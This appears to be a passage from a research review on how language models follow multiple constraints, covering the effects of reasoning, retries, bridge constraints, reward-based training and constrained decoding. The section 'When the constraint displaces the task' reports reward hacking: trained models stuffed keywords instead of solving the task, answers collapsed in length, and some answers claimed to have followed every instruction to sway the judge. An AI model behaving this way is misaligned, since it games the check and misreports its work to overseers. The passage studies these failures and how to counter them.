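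The Qwen3 results determined the grouping, so they were bound to show this split. Four Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent provide an independent test, and all four show the same split. With reasoning, the counting and coordination types gained 10.6 to 20.1 points, while the exact-form types lost 5.3 to 9.6. Three of the four models still gained overall, so the effect of reasoning on a total score depends on the model as well as on the mix of constraints.

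Longer answers explain much of the loss. Reasoning made the Qwen3 models' final answers 11 to 67 words longer on average, and each extra sentence is another chance to break a rule about punctuation or letter case. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the exact-form types lost only 1.6 to 2.3 points. That comparison leaves out the pairs whose answers differed most in length, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss comes from length.

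Models often seem to discuss a constraint while reasoning and then fail to carry it out, so overlooking the constraint is probably not why they fail. Senthil Kumar measured how closely each model's reasoning related to the constraint. For the counting and coordination types, this measure had almost no correlation with success (0.02), and it was highest on average where a model had passed without reasoning and failed with it. The measure comes from a small search-ranking model and is crude.

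The kind of reasoning matters too. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* tested prompts that ask ordinary models to think step by step. With these prompts, Qwen2.5 7B's average over seven benchmarks fell from 72.6% to 68.3%, and Qwen2.5 1.5B's fell from 50.6% to 38.8%. The models tended to paraphrase the request instead of analysing it. On ComplexBench, one of the seven benchmarks, the 7B model's reasoning was only about 80 tokens long.

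Longer reasoning isn't always better, though. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), which tested constraints attached to maths problems, found that compliance fell as reasoning grew longer in all three models it analysed. *When Thinking Fails* suggests that a model's attention shifts away from the constraints while it reasons. But harder problems also take longer to reason about, so the correlation doesn't show that length causes the drop.

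The results therefore do not contradict each other. Without reasoning first, models seldom meet COMPLEXIF's program-checked constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position. They already meet most of IFEval's constraints, so reasoning can improve scores less there, and an added sentence can make an otherwise passing answer fail. Qwen3.5 is also newer than Qwen3, and better training in reasoning may explain some of the difference.

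### Planning, checking and retrying

Vasileva tested three training-free remedies on CSE, each on three models. The first was a prompt that told the model to plan before writing, compared with a control that allowed the same number of tokens but didn't ask for a plan. On the fitted curves, models met 93.0% of single constraints without planning and 90.2% with it, and about 64% in both conditions when given eight constraints. Planning didn't consistently raise or lower the number of constraints at which ISR drops below 50%, and the strongest model did worse with it.

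This is consistent with the gains from reasoning. Two of the three models, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, already reason at length before they answer, so asking them for a plan may add little.

In the second experiment, the model received its own answer back and had to check and revise it. ISR rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Vasileva describes the gain as one to two more constraints satisfied, but not every model benefited. Some of DeepSeek's gain may come from repairing missing answer tags, which were common in its responses.

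A model can correct only the errors it detects. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* let Qwen2.5 7B revise its answers to ComplexBench for up to six rounds. The model usually stopped at the second round because it rated its first answer satisfactory, and it scored 74.0%, compared with 74.5% when it answered only once. If a model miscounts the property manager's 92-word notice as 78 words, asking it to check the length won't help, but giving it a program's count might.

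In the third experiment, the model wrote five answers to each prompt and passed if any one of them met every constraint. The measured gains were much smaller than they would be if each try had the same independent chance of success. In that case, a model that passes 30% of prompts with one try would pass 83% with five (1 − 0.7⁵), a gain of 53 points.

| Model | Largest measured gain | Gain if tries were independent |
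|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 points | 53 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 points | 54 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 points | 51 points |

The five answers were almost always different texts, so repeated answers don't explain the shortfall. Models tend to fail the same prompts when they retry. A model that always passes three prompts in ten and always fails the other seven also has a 30% pass rate, but it gains nothing from retrying. Many failures therefore happen because the model can't do something reliably, not because of bad luck. Vasileva concludes that models repeat the same failure, but the pass rates don't show whether each new answer breaks the same constraint.

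With retries, models could handle one to two more constraints before ISR fell below 50%. In practice, retries require a program or a judge model to pick out the good answer, and a judge model may accept a bad one.

### Adding constraints that reconcile the others

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, add instructions to a request to make the original ones easier to meet. For example, if a text must be both comprehensive and under 200 words, an added "bridge" constraint might ask for short sections with bullet points. The method has four steps:

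1. The model writes 11 answers, and a judge model scores each one on every constraint.
2. For each pair of constraints, a program calculates how much meeting one lowers the score on the other.
3. An algorithm links the constraints in the order that carries the lowest total risk of a violation.
4. Where two linked constraints still conflict, or have little effect on each other, the model writes a bridge between them and adds it to the request.

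The cost of meeting constraint *i* before constraint *j* is

*wᵢⱼ* = (average score on *j* − average score on *j* when *i* is met) / average score on *j*

Suppose that 8 of 11 draft notices are friendly, but only one of the four under 80 words is. The share of friendly notices is 0.73 overall but 0.25 among the short ones, a relative drop of (0.73 − 0.25) / 0.73, or about 0.66. A relative drop above 0.3 counts as a conflict between the two requirements, so the model might add the instruction "Open with one warm sentence and keep the rest to the facts."

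The method reduced violations on IFEval, ComplexBench and FollowBench by 39% compared with ordinary prompts and by 27.7% compared with step-by-step prompts. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model misses 20 constraints in 100, a 39% reduction would leave about 12 misses. With five independent constraints per request, the share of requests in which the model meets all five (ISR) would rise from 33% to 52%.

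The result suggests that constraints interfere with each other more than they do in CSE, which screens out the worst conflicts. But the method also adds bridges between constraints that don't conflict, so some of the gain may come from emphasis or practical advice. Zhao and colleagues present it as a way to avoid the work of correcting drafts, but it starts by writing 11 drafts, and an application with a reliable checker could keep the best of those.

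### Training with rewards from programs

Training changes the model instead of the prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the reward each one receives:

1. Take an instruction from a public training set and add up to six constraints, leaving out combinations known to conflict.
2. Have the model write 16 answers.
3. Check every constraint with a program, and add up the rewards for those that the answer meets.
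4. Compare each answer's reward with the average for its group, and adjust the model so that better answers become more likely and worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For the tenants' notice, programs could award one point for meeting the word limit and one for avoiding exclamation marks. If four answers earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four answers instead break the word limit, the limit has no effect on the comparison. A model therefore has to meet a constraint occasionally before this method can teach it to do so reliably.

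The model, a version of Tülu 3 8B, improved most on constraints about words, although it trained on none of IFBench's types:

| IFBench family | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% |

Lack of practice evidently causes many of the failures, since practice on other constraints helped so much. Counting improved least, so its difficulty may come more from how models write than from unfamiliarity.

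Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, although IFBench's own prompts have at most two. Reasoning also seems to help. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1% on IFBench when trained from its base version with a prompt format that encourages reasoning. Tülu 3 8B, which has the same base model, reached 44.6%. The two runs also differed in other ways, including the maximum answer length.

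Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one that meets every constraint and one that doesn't. With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and direct preference optimisation scored 79.7%. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, the difference was only 1.3 points (30.6% against 29.3%).

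### Training with rewards from checklists

A program can't check whether an answer has a friendly tone, so He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick using checklists. One model, trained on several thousand checklists written by experts, writes a checklist for each training prompt. Another model, trained on human verdicts, judges answers against the checklist. Training raised this judge's agreement with people, measured by F1, from 0.52 to 0.73, about the same as o3-mini's. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge found that it met every item on the checklist, and 0 otherwise.

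Llama 4 Maverick's ISR on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, with the largest gain on instructions in system prompts. Surge AI supplied both the training prompts and the test, so the smaller gain on MultiChallenge, from 37.4% to 40.3%, is better evidence of general improvement. The model's IFEval score barely changed, at about 90%.

An all-or-nothing reward worked better than rewarding the share of questions passed, which gave 53.6%. This is partly expected, because AdvancedIF itself uses all-or-nothing scoring. Oddly, the model trained with the partial reward scored 64.4% on instructions carried over from earlier turns, the best of any version, but only 49.8% on single complex requests, down from 60.7% before training. The comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on this ranking of the rewards.

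*VerIF* (2025) uses both programs and a judge model to check responses during training. Training with both gave 84.5% on IFEval and an ISR of 72.0% on CFBench. Without the programs, the IFEval score fell to 76.2% and the CFBench score hardly changed. Without the judge, the scores fell to 74.7% on IFEval and 59.0% on CFBench. The training covered five broad types of constraint, but scores improved on most of IFEval's types, including some outside those five.

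*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* also rewards both kinds of constraint, but it aims to make the reasoning more useful. It skips a training example if every answer written after reasoning scores worse than the answers written without it. Qwen2.5 1.5B's average over the seven benchmarks rose from 50.6% to 62.4%, while the 7B model's rose only from 72.6% to 73.4%. On IFBench's unseen constraints, the 1.5B model gained about two points and the 7B model about one.

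Training the 7B model on maths problems alone produced 3.8 of the 5.2 points of improvement over untrained step-by-step reasoning. The model may have learned to reason more carefully in general rather than to handle constraints.

### When the constraint displaces the task

A model can earn rewards for meeting constraints without doing the task. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the model had to work out what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit. The answer also had to have at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight six sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the maths problem.

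To discourage this, they added a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is overall. An answer that had already earned a reward for meeting constraints received an extra point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point if it wasn't. The table also gives AlpacaEval scores, which measure general answer quality.

| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
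|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Rewards for constraints | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Rewards for constraints and quality | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The quality reward restored most of the lost quality, but about three quarters of the gain on IFBench disappeared. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the new constraint-following scores as slightly lower, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench.

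Goldstein and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, the training set that accompanies IFBench. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. Their own training set, LIFT-Train, bases most of the reward on content, such as whether a section covers the requested subject. When they trained on LIFT-Train instead, the median stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no answer under 30 words earned a high reward.

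| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Content rewards prevented the collapse in length but didn't make the model much better at following constraints in general. Each training set mainly raised the score on the test built to match it. The changes on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are small enough that some could be due to chance.

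Checklist rewards have a similar weakness, because a model can learn to persuade the judge. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found answers stating that all the instructions had been followed. They added two questions to every checklist, one about unnecessary remarks such as self-evaluation and one about whether the answer was complete. They report that this solved the problem, but they give examples rather than a measured rate of such answers.

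### Enforcing constraints from outside

Software can enforce some constraints while the model writes. A model produces one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that would break a rule. If a response must be JSON, the software allows only tokens that keep it valid, so the output is valid JSON unless the model reaches its token limit first. The same method can enforce a ban on exclamation marks.

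Enforcing a constraint removes one source of failure. If a model meets each of five independent constraints 90% of the time, guaranteeing one of them raises ISR from 59% to 66%, and guaranteeing two raises it to 73%. Vasileva leaves open how much this would delay the collapse in CSE, which tests models without enforcement.

Constrained decoding works only if the software can tell from an unfinished text which tokens would break the rule. It can stop the notice at 79 words, but perhaps mid-sentence and before the model has given the time. It can block a letter, but that may leave the model partway through a sentence with no natural way to finish it. It can't recognise a friendly tone. It can enforce the structure of a JSON object, but every field may still be empty or wrong.

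The property manager could use a template for the notice's primary requirements, with "Tenants of Block B" and "Tuesday, 9 to 12" already filled in. This guarantees the right details appear, but the model could still contradict them in the next sentence by writing that the water will be back by 11.
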